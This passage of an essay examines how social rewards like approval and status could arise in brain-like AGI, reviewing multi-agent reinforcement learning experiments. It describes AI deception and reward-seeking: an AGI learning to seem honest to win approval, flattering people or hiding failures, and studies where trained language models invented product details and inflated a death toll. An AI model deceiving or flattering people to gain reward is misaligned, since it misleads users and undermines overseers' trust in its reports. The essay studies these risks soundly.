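Suppose that Boris, who plays chess for admiration, wins a game at his club while two people watch: a veteran whom everyone asks for advice and a rival whom Boris despises. The invented numbers below show how the same win could produce very different rewards.

| Who judges the win | Friend or enemy, $s$ | Arousal, $a$ | Apparent pleasure, $p$ | Reward |
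|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The rules of chess | – | – | – | +1 |
| The veteran, looking delighted | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | +0.50 |
| The rival, looking annoyed | −0.6 | 0.8 | −0.5 | +0.24 |
| The rival, looking pleased for him | −0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.24 |
| The veteran, imagined at home that evening | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | +0.06 |

The rules give the same score whoever is watching, while Boris's social reward depends on the spectator's expression, how he reads it, and how he feels about the spectator. If the veteran was actually smiling at a text message, Boris still gets the reward, at least until he finds out. The +1 isn't on the same scale as the other rewards, so it doesn't mean that Boris enjoys the score twice as much as the veteran's smile.

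Despising someone can mean seeing them as an enemy or thinking they are a nobody. Boris sees the rival as an enemy, so $s$ is negative. If he merely thought a spectator was a nobody, $s$ might be slightly positive and $a$ close to zero, and he would hardly care what that spectator felt.

The fourth row is the least convincing, since many people would enjoy a rival's grudging respect. When a reader suggested that someone could be a "frenemy," Byrnes replied that we can probably switch rapidly between seeing a person as a friend and as an enemy but can't do both at once. If so, Boris might enjoy the compliment during moments when he sees his rival as a fellow player. This could be right, but it makes the theory harder to test, because almost any reaction would fit some sequence of switches.

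The two players' social rewards don't have to add up to zero either. Boris's opponent loses a point when he gains one, but if she lost after a brilliant sacrifice, the veteran might admire her more than him. A player who wants approval may therefore choose a beautiful losing move that AlphaZero's training would discourage.

### Pride and arbitrary status games

The last row of the table shows how a social reward can arise without an audience. Byrnes thinks the imagined veteran gives Boris much less pleasure than the real one, but Boris can imagine him whenever he likes. Similarly, the drive starts with people who are physically present, and the learned predictors extend it to online upvotes from people we never see.

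Byrnes suspects that many people think about how they look to others thousands of times a day, often without noticing. When someone important to him praises one of his essays, he feels a strong urge to reread it. He thinks this is because he half-imagines that person reading each paragraph and liking it. In his view, the feeling people get from this habit is sometimes what we call pride.

The habit also affects which desires people regard as their own. Suppose you like both reading in bed and walking alone. If your friends admire readers, you will tend to think of reading as part of who you are and of the urge to walk as restlessness that gets in the way. Among friends who admire hikers, it would be the reverse. According to Byrnes, when you think about yourself, you partly see yourself from the outside, which brings some Approval Reward or its opposite. You then try to use willpower to strengthen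 the desires that feel good from this angle.

What people admire can be nearly arbitrary. If everyone at a school likes baggy jeans partly because everyone else does, the fashion can sustain itself, and skinny jeans could have caught on just as easily. Teenagers also choose whose opinions to care about. Byrnes observes that 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore, or deliberately offend, 40-year-olds. A club full of players like Boris might come to prize wins with some obscure opening, even if that opening loses more games. AlphaZero's score can't change this way because it doesn't depend on what other players admire.

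Approval Reward may not explain all of this by itself. One reader pointed out that punishing a dishonest person earns approval only if onlookers already understand punishment as a sign that you value honesty, which they couldn't learn if nobody punished anyone. Byrnes agreed that the practice needs another starting point. He suggested that people first get angry at others who make their lives worse, as when one sister argues for sushi and the other wants pizza. Everyone then learns that anger shows what a person cares about, and people can start using it to impress their friends. The reader found this plausible, though Byrnes hasn't explained in detail how someone comes to see her sister as an enemy during an argument about dinner.

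### Did evolution aim at status?

Eli Tyre makes a more optimistic argument in *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*. Natural selection favors *inclusive genetic fitness*, roughly the number of copies of your genes that you help to pass on, including through relatives. People generally don't want this, as their use of contraception shows. But Tyre thinks natural selection did far better at making people want status. The things that bring status vary widely, from money to technical skill to military success, but people in very different cultures recognize them and seek them. Some spend decades on careers that didn't exist when the human brain evolved.

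Tyre contrasts the pursuit of status with sexual attraction. Many men are attracted to physical features that once indicated fertility, and they remain attracted after learning that a particular woman is infertile. Tyre couldn't write a similar list of features for status. People pursue prestige even on internet forums, where they may know each other only by username. He concludes that evolution managed to connect human planning to an abstract concept that each person has to learn.

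Tyre later called his original post badly written and narrowed the claim. He was rejecting one explanation of evolution's failure to align humans, that evolution can only make creatures want things close to what their senses detect. He wasn't saying that evolution had aligned humans or that aligning AI would be easy.

The main objection, which Tyre raised as a possibility himself, is that "status" may just be our name for whatever people turned out to seek. A reviewer noted that grooming is a mark of status in some primates, but learning this had not made the reviewer look for opportunities to be groomed. People seek human status, and our concept of human status may come from watching what people seek. Another commenter complained that the idea can explain any choice after the fact. For example, it can explain whether a man goes out with his friends, which improves his standing with them,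 or stays late at work, which improves his chances of promotion.

This objection is strong against the claim that evolution succeeded. To call something a success, we need to know the aim before we see the result, and natural selection wasn't aiming at status. The objection is weaker against Tyre's narrower claim. Forum users and generals both want the same thing, whatever we call it, and make elaborate plans to get it, but their senses give them very different evidence of having it.

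Byrnes thinks Approval Reward can explain how. The drive begins with people who are present and spreads to situations that the brain represents in a similar way. It depends on overlapping concepts. "I am happy" and "you are happy" both involve happiness, so a predictor that learned from your own feelings can also respond to someone else's. Genetic fitness has no such overlap, and you can't observe in your lifetime how much of it you achieved. So the success that impressed Tyre may depend on a mechanism that works for some social goals and few other goals.

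Byrnes also expects approval and status to diverge in some circumstances. For example, people might become addicted to digital friends that flatter them. Someone with a thousand such friends would have plenty of apparent approval but no status, if status means the respect of other people. Byrnes suspects there may be no definite answer to whether Approval Reward is a drive for status or for something that overlaps with it, because people adjust what they mean by status to fit what they observe.

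### Learning to feel shame

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes thinks people learn much more of this from one another. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2024), she argues against the theory that humans inherit mental mechanisms specialized for social rules. She thinks genes provide powerful general-purpose learning and some small adjustments, such as a tendency to notice faces and voices and a greater sensitivity to social rewards. Children learn the rest by talking to, watching and playing with other people. In her view, this includes emotions such as guilt and shame. A child starts with feelings that are only good or bad, and strong or weak, and learns from others to experience some of them as shame.

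Some of her evidence comes from differences in upbringing. Children in China begin at about age three to favor people they have seen helping others, while children in Germany begin at about five. Among 10- to 15-year-olds, moral reasoning develops further when parents and friends ask for their opinions and discuss conflicts the children have actually faced.

She also cites brain studies in which people rated faces or music and then found out what others thought. Learning that others agreed with them activated the brain's reward system, as food and money do. Heyes takes this as evidence that people learn norms with general-purpose mechanisms. It is weak evidence against Byrnes, because he also thinks social drives send their rewards into a general-purpose learning system. The studies don't show what made agreement rewarding.

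Heyes and Byrnes have more in common than the words "innate" and "learned" suggest. Both think that people inherit some sensitivity to social rewards, not a list of rules. They disagree about how elaborate that sensitivity is. Heyes's version might be little more than a liking for smiles and attention, while Byrnes's includes a way to read feelings and a switch between friend and enemy.

Byrnes gives several reasons for thinking the desire for admiration is innate. Young children crave it even when it brings them no obvious benefit. He would be happier to learn that Tom Hanks secretly admired him than that an obscure official did, even if the official could do more for him. The desire seems to exist in every culture, but its strength varies greatly between people, and some psychopaths seem to lack it. Innate sensitivity to pain varies in a similar way, whereas nearly everyone learns useful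 tricks like scratching an itch with a fingernail.

Heyes's standards of evidence weaken this case. She argues that a trait's early development suggests it is innate only if children haven't had enough opportunity to learn it. By the time a child starts showing off, smiles and hugs have accompanied food and comfort for years. Societies might also develop similar motives because they face similar problems. Even the argument from psychopaths is uncertain, because Heyes cites evidence that their general-purpose learning is impaired too.

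Heyes and Byrnes disagree most sharply over whether people can learn to want something for its own sake. Heyes describes a Victorian child who stands up whenever an adult enters the room. At first she does it because the adults smile. After enough repetition, the feeling of standing up in that setting becomes rewarding, and she enjoys it without expecting a smile. On Byrnes's view, her enjoyment would fade if the smiles stopped and she stopped imagining them, just as Clara's fondness for applause would fade without the prizes. This is hard to test because approval seldom stops completely during childhood.

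If Byrnes is right, programmers could keep the desire for admiration out of a brain-like AGI by leaving out one fairly specific mechanism. But a much simpler reward might be enough to start that desire if Heyes is right. An AGI that got a small reward each time a user said "thank you" could perhaps learn something like pride from the people around it, even if its programmers had never thought about status. Either way, the reward inference holds, because something in the reward function has to make other people's reactions matter, though the programmers might not recognize it as a social drive when they write it.

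### Wanting something other than the score

Even a fixed reward function that responds only to the outside world doesn't determine what the trained agent will want. Suppose AlphaZero could also see a lamp that, during training, lit up exactly when it won. An agent that wanted to win and an agent that wanted to light the lamp would play identically and receive the same scores. If someone then rewired the lamp to light up whenever a queen was captured, the first agent would keep playing for checkmate, while the second would start trying to capture queens.

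Researchers call this failure *goal misgeneralization*. The agent learns a goal that works well in training, then competently pursues the wrong thing in a new situation. In the lamp example, the programmers wrote exactly the reward function they intended, and it never gave a wrong score, but the training games didn't distinguish between the two goals. Further training could correct the queen hunter, because capturing queens would no longer reliably lead to wins, but it might capture many more queens before that happened.

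An agent could want the reward signal itself rather than the lamp. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats this as a natural hypothesis because wanting reward is a simple goal that leads directly to high reward. But the essay argues that the same reasoning makes several other motivations plausible, since agents with those motivations would do just as well in training. We therefore can't identify an agent's motivation from high scores alone.

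*Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to compare agents that reason about how to get reward with agents that behave well without thinking about reward. In the model, more varied training favors the reward-seekers. Enough variety can make their kind of reasoning dominant even if it is very rare at first, and the variety required rises roughly as a power of that initial rarity. AlphaZero trained on a single game, while a brain-like AGI would face many kinds of tasks. The model therefore gives some reason to expect more reward-seeking from the AGI, though real training may not follow such a simple pattern.

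A social reward makes goal misgeneralization especially likely, because the reward function responds to appearances. Suppose programmers make an AGI want the approval of someone called Hugh, hoping that it will become honest. The AGI is rewarded when Hugh approves, and in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes points out that his approval won't always follow honest behavior. Byrnes expects the AGI to learn to *seem* honest before it learns to be honest, because seeming honest predicts Hugh's immediate reaction. A chess agent can't make this particular mistake, because it earns the point for checkmate only by actually delivering it.

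## Game-trained agents with evolved or social rewards

Some game-trained agents have richer reward functions than AlphaZero's. Researchers have trained agents whose rewards changed during training, depended on how the agent compared with its peers, or came from an audience's votes. Each of these experiments narrows a different part of the gap between a game score and a social reward.

### Capture the Flag

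*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki et al., 2018) describes DeepMind agents trained to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the shooting game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two try to carry each other's flag home. Players can tag opponents to send them back to base. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

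Agents rewarded only for winning learned nothing. Each agent took 4,500 actions in a match and got a single result at the end, which gave it very little information about which actions had helped. Discounting made this worse. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a win at the end of a match counted at the start for about $2 \times 10^{-20}$ of its full value.

Jaderberg and colleagues therefore gave each agent an internal reward for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up the opponents' flag or getting tagged. Training then ran in two loops:

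1. *The inner loop* is ordinary reinforcement learning. The agent learns to collect as much internal reward as it can during a match, $\sum_t \gamma^t w(\rho_t)$, where $\rho_t$ is the event at step $t$ and $w$ is the agent's own table of what each event is worth.
2. *The outer loop* changes the table. The training program estimates from match results how likely one agent's team is to beat another's. It overwrites weaker agents with copies of stronger ones, including both their skills and their reward tables. Each copied value then has a 5% chance of moving up or down by 20%. The new agent plays 1,000 games before the program can change it again.

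Only winning counts in the outer loop, and the inner loop never uses the final result directly. The program ran both loops on 30 agents for about 450,000 games. Early in training, the agents' tables put a lot of weight on picking up the opponents' flag. Later that weight fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for conceding a capture doubled. Toward the end, the agents also spent more time defending their base. Two professional game testers practiced against a fixed pair of trained agents for twelve hours and still won only a quarter of their matches.

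A game-playing agent's reward function can change during training without a programmer revising it. The outer loop somewhat resembles natural selection in human history, and the inner loop somewhat resembles learning during a lifetime. But a Capture the Flag agent inherits its predecessor's skills along with its rewards, whereas people aren't born with what their parents learned.

Evolution could also change the rewards only in limited ways. The researchers chose the 13 events and decided whether each was good or bad. Changing a reward by 20% can't change its sign, so no agent could evolve a positive reward for getting tagged. None of the events concerned what other players thought. The most social ones were a teammate's successes, such as capturing the flag, which earned a reward because they helped the team win.

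The program ranked the agents by Elo rating, matched each one with opponents of similar strength, and used the ratings to decide which agents to overwrite. An agent's rating therefore affected whether its reward table survived. But no agent received a reward for having a high rating, so the researchers could select for rank without making it a goal for the agents.

### A reputation reward in Clean Up

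*Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adds something like reputation to the reward. The game, Clean Up, has five players, an orchard and a river. Players score by collecting apples, but apples stop growing if the river gets too dirty, and pollution keeps accumulating. Cleaning the river earns no points and takes a player away from the orchard, so each player would rather the others did it. Most multi-agent learning algorithms never learn to cooperate in this game.

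The researchers added an intrinsic reward $r_i$ to the reward from the game, $r_e$:

$$r = r_e + r_i$$

$$r_i = -\alpha \max(\bar{c} - c_{\text{self}}, 0) - \beta \max(c_{\text{self}} - \bar{c}, 0)$$

Here $c_{\text{self}}$ measures how much the agent has cleaned recently, and $\bar{c}$ is the group average. $c_{\text{self}}$ rises by 1 on each step in which the agent cleans and loses 3% of its value on every step, so the effect of cleaning halves in about 23 steps. A game lasts 1,000 steps.

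The value of $\alpha$ varied between agents from 2.4 to 3.0, and $\beta$ from 0.16 to 0.20. The penalty for falling behind the group was therefore about 15 times the penalty for getting ahead of it by the same amount. Suppose one agent has a cleaning score of 10 and the other four have zero, so the average is 2. With $\alpha = 2.7$ and $\beta = 0.18$, each idle agent loses $2.7 \times 2 = 5.4$, while the cleaner loses only $0.18 \times 8 = 1.44$. But if nobody cleans, all the scores are zero and $r_i$ penalizes nobody.

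Hughes and colleagues connect this formula to *competitive altruism*, the theory that people compete to look more generous than their peers. The formula captures only half of that. The intrinsic reward is never positive and reaches its maximum of zero when an agent has cleaned exactly as much as the average, so it strongly discourages cleaning less than average but also slightly discourages cleaning more. Modeling Boris, who plays chess to be admired, would require a plus sign in front of $\beta$.

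The researchers tested the effect of reputation by comparing two conditions. In the *identifiable* condition, every player had a different color, and bars on the screen showed how much each had cleaned recently. In the *anonymous* condition, the other players all looked alike. People saw only their own bar, and the simulator added heavy noise to the software agents' information about cleaning. The researchers trained 120 agents for each condition. They also recruited 120 people, who played seven rounds of about two minutes in each condition and earned half a penny per point.

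| Average per group and round | Identifiable | Anonymous | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Agents: points | 604 | 339 | +78% |
| Agents: steps spent cleaning | 422 | 299 | +41% |
| Humans: points | 1,227 | 982 | +25% |
| Humans: steps spent cleaning | 396 | 337 | +18% |

The humans' rounds had twice as many steps and their apples grew back faster, so we can't compare their point totals with the agents'. The effect goes in the same direction for both but is much larger for the agents. When they were identifiable, both humans and agents took turns cleaning the river rather than dividing it into territories, although nobody had told the agents to do this. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agents' turn-taking rose from 0.56 in the anonymous condition to 0.75 in the identifiable one, while the humans' rose only from 0.58 to 0.62.

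People said they worried more about what others thought of their cleaning when they were identifiable, averaging 4.0 on a seven-point scale against 1.8 when they were anonymous. This fits a concern for reputation, but it doesn't show that they valued reputation for its own sake. Players could also give up four points to fine someone 40, and it is easier to fine a shirker if you can tell who it is. So Clara, who plays for the prize money, would also have cleaned more when identifiable. Hughes and colleagues don't claim that reputation must be what makes people cooperate in this game.

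By the end of training, after the group had discovered cleaning, the intrinsic reward was tiny compared with the reward from apples. Hughes and colleagues think the reputation penalty mattered mainly because it pushed the agents to try cleaning during training. A social term in a more capable agent's reward function could likewise shape what the agent learns and later contribute very little to its total reward.

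### Altruism that evolved

Hughes and colleagues wrote their social term by hand. In an earlier DeepMind experiment, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, left much of that work to evolution. They used Clean Up and a second game, Harvest, in which apples grow back only near other apples, so greedy players soon strip the orchard bare. Each agent received its own score plus an intrinsic reward from a tiny neural network:

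$$u = \mathbf{v}^{\top} \sigma(\mathbf{W}^{\top}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b})$$

The list $\mathbf{f}$ contains the recent scores of all five players, and $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero. The network has just 14 adjustable numbers, in $\mathbf{v}$, $\mathbf{W}$ and $\mathbf{b}$. Depending on their values, another player's success could raise an agent's reward, lower it or leave it unchanged. Evolution set these numbers over many matches, while reinforcement learning taught the agents to play.

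When each agent had its own reward network, met random partners and survived according to its own score, altruism didn't evolve. In Clean Up, these agents did no better than agents without an intrinsic reward, whose groups had a total score of about zero. In Harvest, they did only moderately better. Evolutionary theory predicts this, because an agent that is rewarded for other agents' success spends time cleaning while its less altruistic partners eat.

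Altruism did evolve under two other arrangements. In one, the program put agents that had recently cooperated into the same matches, so generous agents mostly helped one another. This matching didn't help agents without a reward network. In the other, all five players in a match shared a reward network. Evolution selected that network by the group's total score, but still selected each agent's playing skills by its own score. Players then cooperated even when matched at random. Selecting reward networks by group score was therefore sufficient for altruism to evolve, but not necessary.

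The two games also produced different motives. In Clean Up, agents only needed to find other players' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, the network developed large weights of opposite sign, and Wang and colleagues suggest that agents there also needed a way to keep others from taking too many apples.

The altruism that evolved in Clean Up is closer to Byrnes's Sympathy Reward than to his Approval Reward, because an agent is rewarded when other players eat apples, whether or not they know who cleaned the river.

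Byrnes doubts that developers would search for reward functions by a process like evolution, because of the computation required. The search in this experiment covered 14 numbers, which is manageable if someone has already decided that the inputs should be other players' scores. A developer who ran a larger search of this kind might end up with social motives that nobody had chosen. In these experiments, the motives that evolved depended on how the program grouped the agents and whose score it counted. The result doesn't contradict the reward inference, because the altruism still came from the reward function. But it weakens the premise that programmers would write that function themselves and so know what was in it.

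### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to persuade an audience, which the agents in these games didn't have to do. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two versions of a sales pitch, campaign statement or social media post. Another language model then played 20 readers with different personalities, who commented on both versions and picked the one they preferred.

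Training made the model more likely to produce the version most readers chose, along with the reasoning that had led to it. The same model wrote both versions, so the method is close to self-play, with readers instead of game rules deciding which version wins. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments.

El and Zou then had the trained models compete against the originals on new material, and used GPT-4o to look for false or misleading content. The table shows the results for text feedback. A gain of 5 points means readers chose the trained model's text 55% of the time.

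| Model and task | Gain in win rate (points) | Misleading before training | Misleading after training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen, sales | +0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | +5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | +3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | +4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | +7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | +2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In five of the six rows, the model became more successful and less honest, even though El and Zou had told the models to stick to the facts. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the product description never mentioned silicone. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became both more popular and more accurate.

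Most of these changes are small in absolute terms. Out of 1,024 items per test, Qwen's misleading sales pitches increased from about 9 to about 13, and its sales hardly improved. The increase in its misleading social media posts, from about 17 to about 49, is harder to dismiss.

The results also depend on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated readers by age, income and other demographic facts instead of by biography, misleading sales pitches and populist campaign rhetoric still became more common on average, but disinformation in campaign statements didn't change. Human raters also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original model's in 56% of 925 comparisons.

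The simulated readers judged only the texts they were shown, so an invented detail could win votes as easily as a true one. The hypothetical AGI that learns from Hugh's approval has the same problem. El and Zou point out that real users might know enough to punish some fabrications.

Dishonesty does not show that a model has come to want approval, though. The training only made winning texts more likely, and El and Zou acknowledge that a model may have picked up a style that its readers like. Models also become less honest when their reward doesn't depend on an audience's approval. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language models to bargain for their own benefit. The models became better bargainers and less honest, whether they were buying or selling. When both sides learned together through self-play, their combined benefit fell. Rewarding results is therefore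 enough to encourage deception if the results depend on someone who can be fooled.

### Counters and other people's opinions

A skeptic could object that none of this involves caring what others think. The programmers wrote the reward formulas or chose their inputs, and the software supplied those inputs directly. Clean Up's simulator counted how often each agent cleaned, and the evolved altruists received the other players' exact scores. Boris, by contrast, has to work out from a glance or a remark whether the club veteran admires him, and he can get it wrong.

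For the game-playing agents, this objection is mostly right. The Capture the Flag agents learned concepts about one another. In one agent, Jaderberg and colleagues found a neuron active only when the agent's teammate was holding the flag. But the agent's reward was calculated from events the game recorded, not from this learned concept. So an agent can understand other players in detail even if its reward function doesn't use that understanding.

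The reputation in Clean Up also differs from a real one because it measures what an agent did rather than what others believe about it. An agent's count would go up even if it cleaned while nobody was looking, and it couldn't raise the count by pretending to clean or by blaming the dirty river on another agent. This removes the gap between deserving a good reputation and having one, and much of the trouble with social rewards comes from that gap.

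Two experiments partly address the objection. Wang and colleagues tried a version in which the reward network received the other players' value estimates instead of their recent scores, so one agent's reward depended on what another had learned to expect. Groups with a shared reward network did better than groups with no intrinsic reward, but they generally did worse, and less consistently, than groups whose networks used recent scores. The researchers think this is because the value estimates are poor early in training, which makes the intrinsic reward misleading until they improve. A brain-like AGI whose social reward depended on its understanding of people might have a similar problem, because it would understand them poorly at first.

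In the other experiment, agents decided one another's reputations. Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, placed 400 agents on a grid, where each repeatedly played the Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbors. In this game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each agent had one network that chose whether to cooperate and another that graded its neighbors from 0 to 1.

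The grades meant nothing at first. Each agent learned to grade in ways that made its neighbors' behavior more useful to it, with a small penalty for disagreeing with other graders. An agent's reputation $P$ was a running average of the grades it received, and its total reward was

$$r = [\beta + (1 - \beta)P]\, r_{\text{env}}$$

where $r_{\text{env}}$ is the payoff from the game and $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1, unrelated to the $\beta$ in Clean Up. If $\beta$ were 0.5, an agent with the worst possible reputation would keep half of its payoff.

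The agents learned to give defectors reputations below 0.1, while cooperators averaged around 0.75 even when the temptation to defect was fairly strong. Ren and colleagues also tested agents that could see reputations but got no reward for having a good one:

| Share of agents cooperating | Weaker temptation | Stronger temptation |
|---|---:|---:|
| No reputations | 0% | 0% |
| Reputations visible, but not in the reward | 95% | 0% |
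| Reputations in the reward | 100% | 98% |

Clara's kind of interest in reputation was enough for agents to cooperate when the temptation to defect was weak, because neighbors could treat an agent according to its record. When the temptation was stronger, agents cooperated only if reputation was part of their reward, as it is for Boris.

In this experiment, the simulator no longer decided what counted as good behavior, but the programmers still wrote the formula, and each agent received its grades directly instead of having to work out what its neighbors thought. Because the formula multiplies the payoff by reputation, a bad reputation shrinks losses as well as gains. Few people would feel better about being cheated because everyone also despised them.

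These experiments can still show what a social reward does once an agent has one, without explaining where the reward comes from. A learning algorithm responds to the reward signal it gets, regardless of how the rest of the system produced it. Similarly, researchers can learn a lot about a hormone by injecting it into an animal, even if they don't know what makes the gland release it. Clean Up shows that a penalty for falling behind one's peers can lead a group to cooperate, and that the effect weakens when agents can't keep track of one another. If Byrnes's proposed circuit for Approval Reward exists, it must also send a signal to the learning system.

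The reply works less well when an agent can influence how the signal is produced. An AGI with Approval Reward might flatter people, hide its failures or look for an easier audience to please. A Clean Up agent could not influence its cleaning count in any of these ways, but El and Zou's models could sway their readers' votes.

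## Rank that emerges without a drive for rank

The Clean Up agents kept pace with their group because their reward function penalized falling behind. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) used no such penalty in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, and their agents still formed a pecking order.

Each population had six agents with separate neural networks. In every episode, the software sorted them into three random pairs, and each pair played one round of Chicken. The game takes its name from a dare in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses face. An agent saw only its opponent's number, then chose *hawk* (keep going) or *dove* (swerve) and received these points:

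| | Opponent plays dove | Opponent plays hawk |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agent plays dove | 0 | −2 |
| Agent plays hawk | 5 | −10 |

A standard reinforcement learning algorithm updated each network after every 512 episodes. No agent received any reward for holding a rank or outscoring its opponent.

Rachum and colleagues trained 300 populations. Pairs settled into fixed roles, with one agent nearly always playing hawk and the other dove. These roles carry over from one episode to the next because the networks store them. The populations produced 248 different hierarchies, and none appeared more than three times. Only 17 of the 248 contained a cycle, in which A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A. The rest ranked the agents in order from top to bottom.

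Luck seems to have determined each agent's place in the order. Six agents can be ranked in 720 orders. If each population without a cycle had been assigned an order at random, we would expect about 234 different orders, and the experiment produced 231. But luck doesn't explain why so many populations avoided cycles. If each of the 15 pairs had settled its roles by a separate coin toss, only about 2% of populations would have done so. A likely reason is that an agent uses the same network against everyone, so learning that hawk works against one opponent makes it more likely to play hawk against the others.

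The researchers also compared their agents with hens and mice. In both the mice and the agents, cycles were least common at the very top and bottom of the hierarchy. The researchers chose the learning rate that made the match closest, which weakens the resemblance as evidence.

### What the roles are worth

Suppose the agents can't tell one another apart and all play hawk with the same probability $h$. They have no reason to change $h$ when hawk and dove pay equally well:

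$$5(1-h) - 10h = -2h$$

This gives $h = 5/13$, or about 38%. Each agent then averages about −0.77 points per round, and both agents play hawk in about 15% of rounds.

With settled roles, the dominant agent gets 5 and the subordinate gets −2, for an average of 1.5. Neither gains by changing its move alone, since the subordinate would get −10 by rebelling and the dominant agent would get 0 by backing down. In a linear hierarchy of six, the agents average 5, 3.6, 2.2, 0.8, −0.6 and −2, from top to bottom. Only the lowest agent does worse than it would if the agents couldn't recognize each other.

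Taking turns at playing hawk would also average 1.5 points and would be fairer. The identifiable agents in Clean Up took turns cleaning the river, but the Chicken agents couldn't take turns because they had no record of earlier rounds.

To test whether the roles depended on recognition, Rachum and colleagues replaced the opponent's number with a random one in a growing share of episodes. As that share grew, the difference between paired agents' hawk rates shrank and the hierarchy faded. Some inequality could survive even without recognition. If two agents always played hawk and the other four always played dove, none would gain by switching. But that would create two classes with no order within either.

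A hierarchy could also outlast most of its members. The researchers kept two agents from a trained population and replaced the other four with untrained agents, each taking the number of the agent it replaced. The newcomers ended up ranked among themselves much as their predecessors had been, with a median of 80% of relationships pointing the same way, compared with 50% expected by chance. The trained agents yielded to newcomers whose predecessors had outranked them and punished any others that played hawk. This presumably made some newcomers bolder than others before they had established ranks among themselves.

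### Status behavior and a status drive

These agents push some rivals around, defer to others and punish insubordination. Their rank fits what Zeng and colleagues call dominance, because it rests on their power to make others worse off. Yet the reward function contains only points from the game.

Clara, who wants a high chess rating for the prize money, at least knows that ratings exist and plans to raise hers. A Chicken agent in effect learns five numbers, its probabilities of playing hawk against each of the other agents. It has no information about whether agent 2 dominates agent 4, so it can't determine its own place in the order.

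The experiment supports the first premise of the emergence inference, that competition can produce rank nobody programmed. It gives less support to the conclusion that an AGI among rivals would *seek* status. In every settled pair, one agent learned to yield, and the agent at the bottom kept accepting −2 because every rebellion led to a larger loss. Rachum and colleagues suggest that agents able to take their opponents' learning into account might do something closer to climbing in rank, by behaving in ways that teach others to defer. A brain-like AGI would plan ahead and understand that others learn, so it could do this too.

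### Telling the two apart

A test for a status drive has to separate rank from the rewards it usually brings.

One way is to change the payoff. Suppose researchers cut the reward for playing hawk against dove from 5 to −1 and change nothing else. Dove is now the better move whatever the opponent does, since it earns 0 instead of −1 against dove and −2 instead of −10 against hawk. With further training, the hierarchy should disappear. An agent with a status drive would also get some reward $d$ each time an opponent yielded, so it would keep playing hawk against a submissive opponent as long as $d$ was greater than 1. The test only works if the agents can keep learning, because a network whose training had ended would keep playing hawk even without a status drive, and we could mistake that for evidence of one.

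Another test is to offer a lead that brings nothing and see what an agent will pay for it. Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, gave eight language models choices about how many points they and a peer would receive. One set of options looked like this:

| Option | Own points | Peer's points | Lead |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| B | 4 | 1 | +3 |
| C | 2 | −2 | +4 |
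| D | −1 | −6 | +5 |

An agent that wants only points should choose A. If it also values each point of lead at $w$ points of its own, B becomes better than A when $w$ exceeds 0.2, C becomes better than B above 2, and D becomes better than C above 3. Choices like these can therefore show whether an agent prefers being ahead and how strongly. Some models gave up points to reduce their peer's advantage, while others maximized their own. But the prompt described a 100-point evaluation, so a model might have assumed that finishing first would bring some benefit. Being ahead on points is also different from being respected.

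A third test removes the audience. This would change nothing for the Chicken agents, because no third agent sees their rounds. It would affect both Boris, who plays chess to be admired, and Clara, who might be invited to a tournament with larger prizes if news of a brilliant win spread. The result would also be hard to interpret, because Boris might imagine the club veteran watching. A better test uses an audience whose opinion has no practical value to the players. If Boris and Clara played in front of tourists who were leaving town that night, Boris would still have a reason to show off, but Clara would not.

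Data from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, show why a test for a status drive needs an audience whose opinion brings the agent no other benefit. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they posted more after receiving many upvotes. This could reflect a desire for approval, but upvotes may also have had some other value, since the platform had incentives for minting digital tokens, according to *Let There Be Claws* (2026). Upvotes were distributed far more unequally than posts, with a Gini coefficient of 0.992 against 0.601, but this doesn't show that any agent wanted attention.

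### When evolution shapes the reward

The Chicken agents' reward function never changed, whereas rewards can evolve in a model that the biologist Olof Leimar published in 2021. Leimar and Bshary (2022) describe and extend the model in *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution*. Simulated animals live in groups of eight and learn from their fights whom to challenge. Their genes determine how fast they learn, how far they generalize from one opponent to another, and how much reward they get from acting aggressively. In the 2021 model, all reproduction depended on rank, so traits that helped an animal rise tended to spread.

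Stable hierarchies formed here too, but rank followed fighting ability, with a correlation of 0.85 to 0.89 between the two in most versions of the extended model. The Chicken agents did not differ in strength, so their ranks could not reflect it.

When Leimar and Bshary removed every penalty for fighting, hierarchies did not form, because nobody had a reason to submit. The same would happen in Chicken if each side lost 1 point in a fight instead of 10. Hawk would then be the better move against everyone, and no agent would learn to yield. The inference that rank will emerge therefore requires both rivals and conflicts that leave the loser worse off than deferring would.

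The Chicken agents lacked the inherited reward for aggression. This reward isn't quite a status drive, since it depends on the act itself, regardless of rank or deference. But it can make aggression attractive even when the aggressor gains nothing else, so an animal can come to want for its own sake a behavior that helped its ancestors reproduce.

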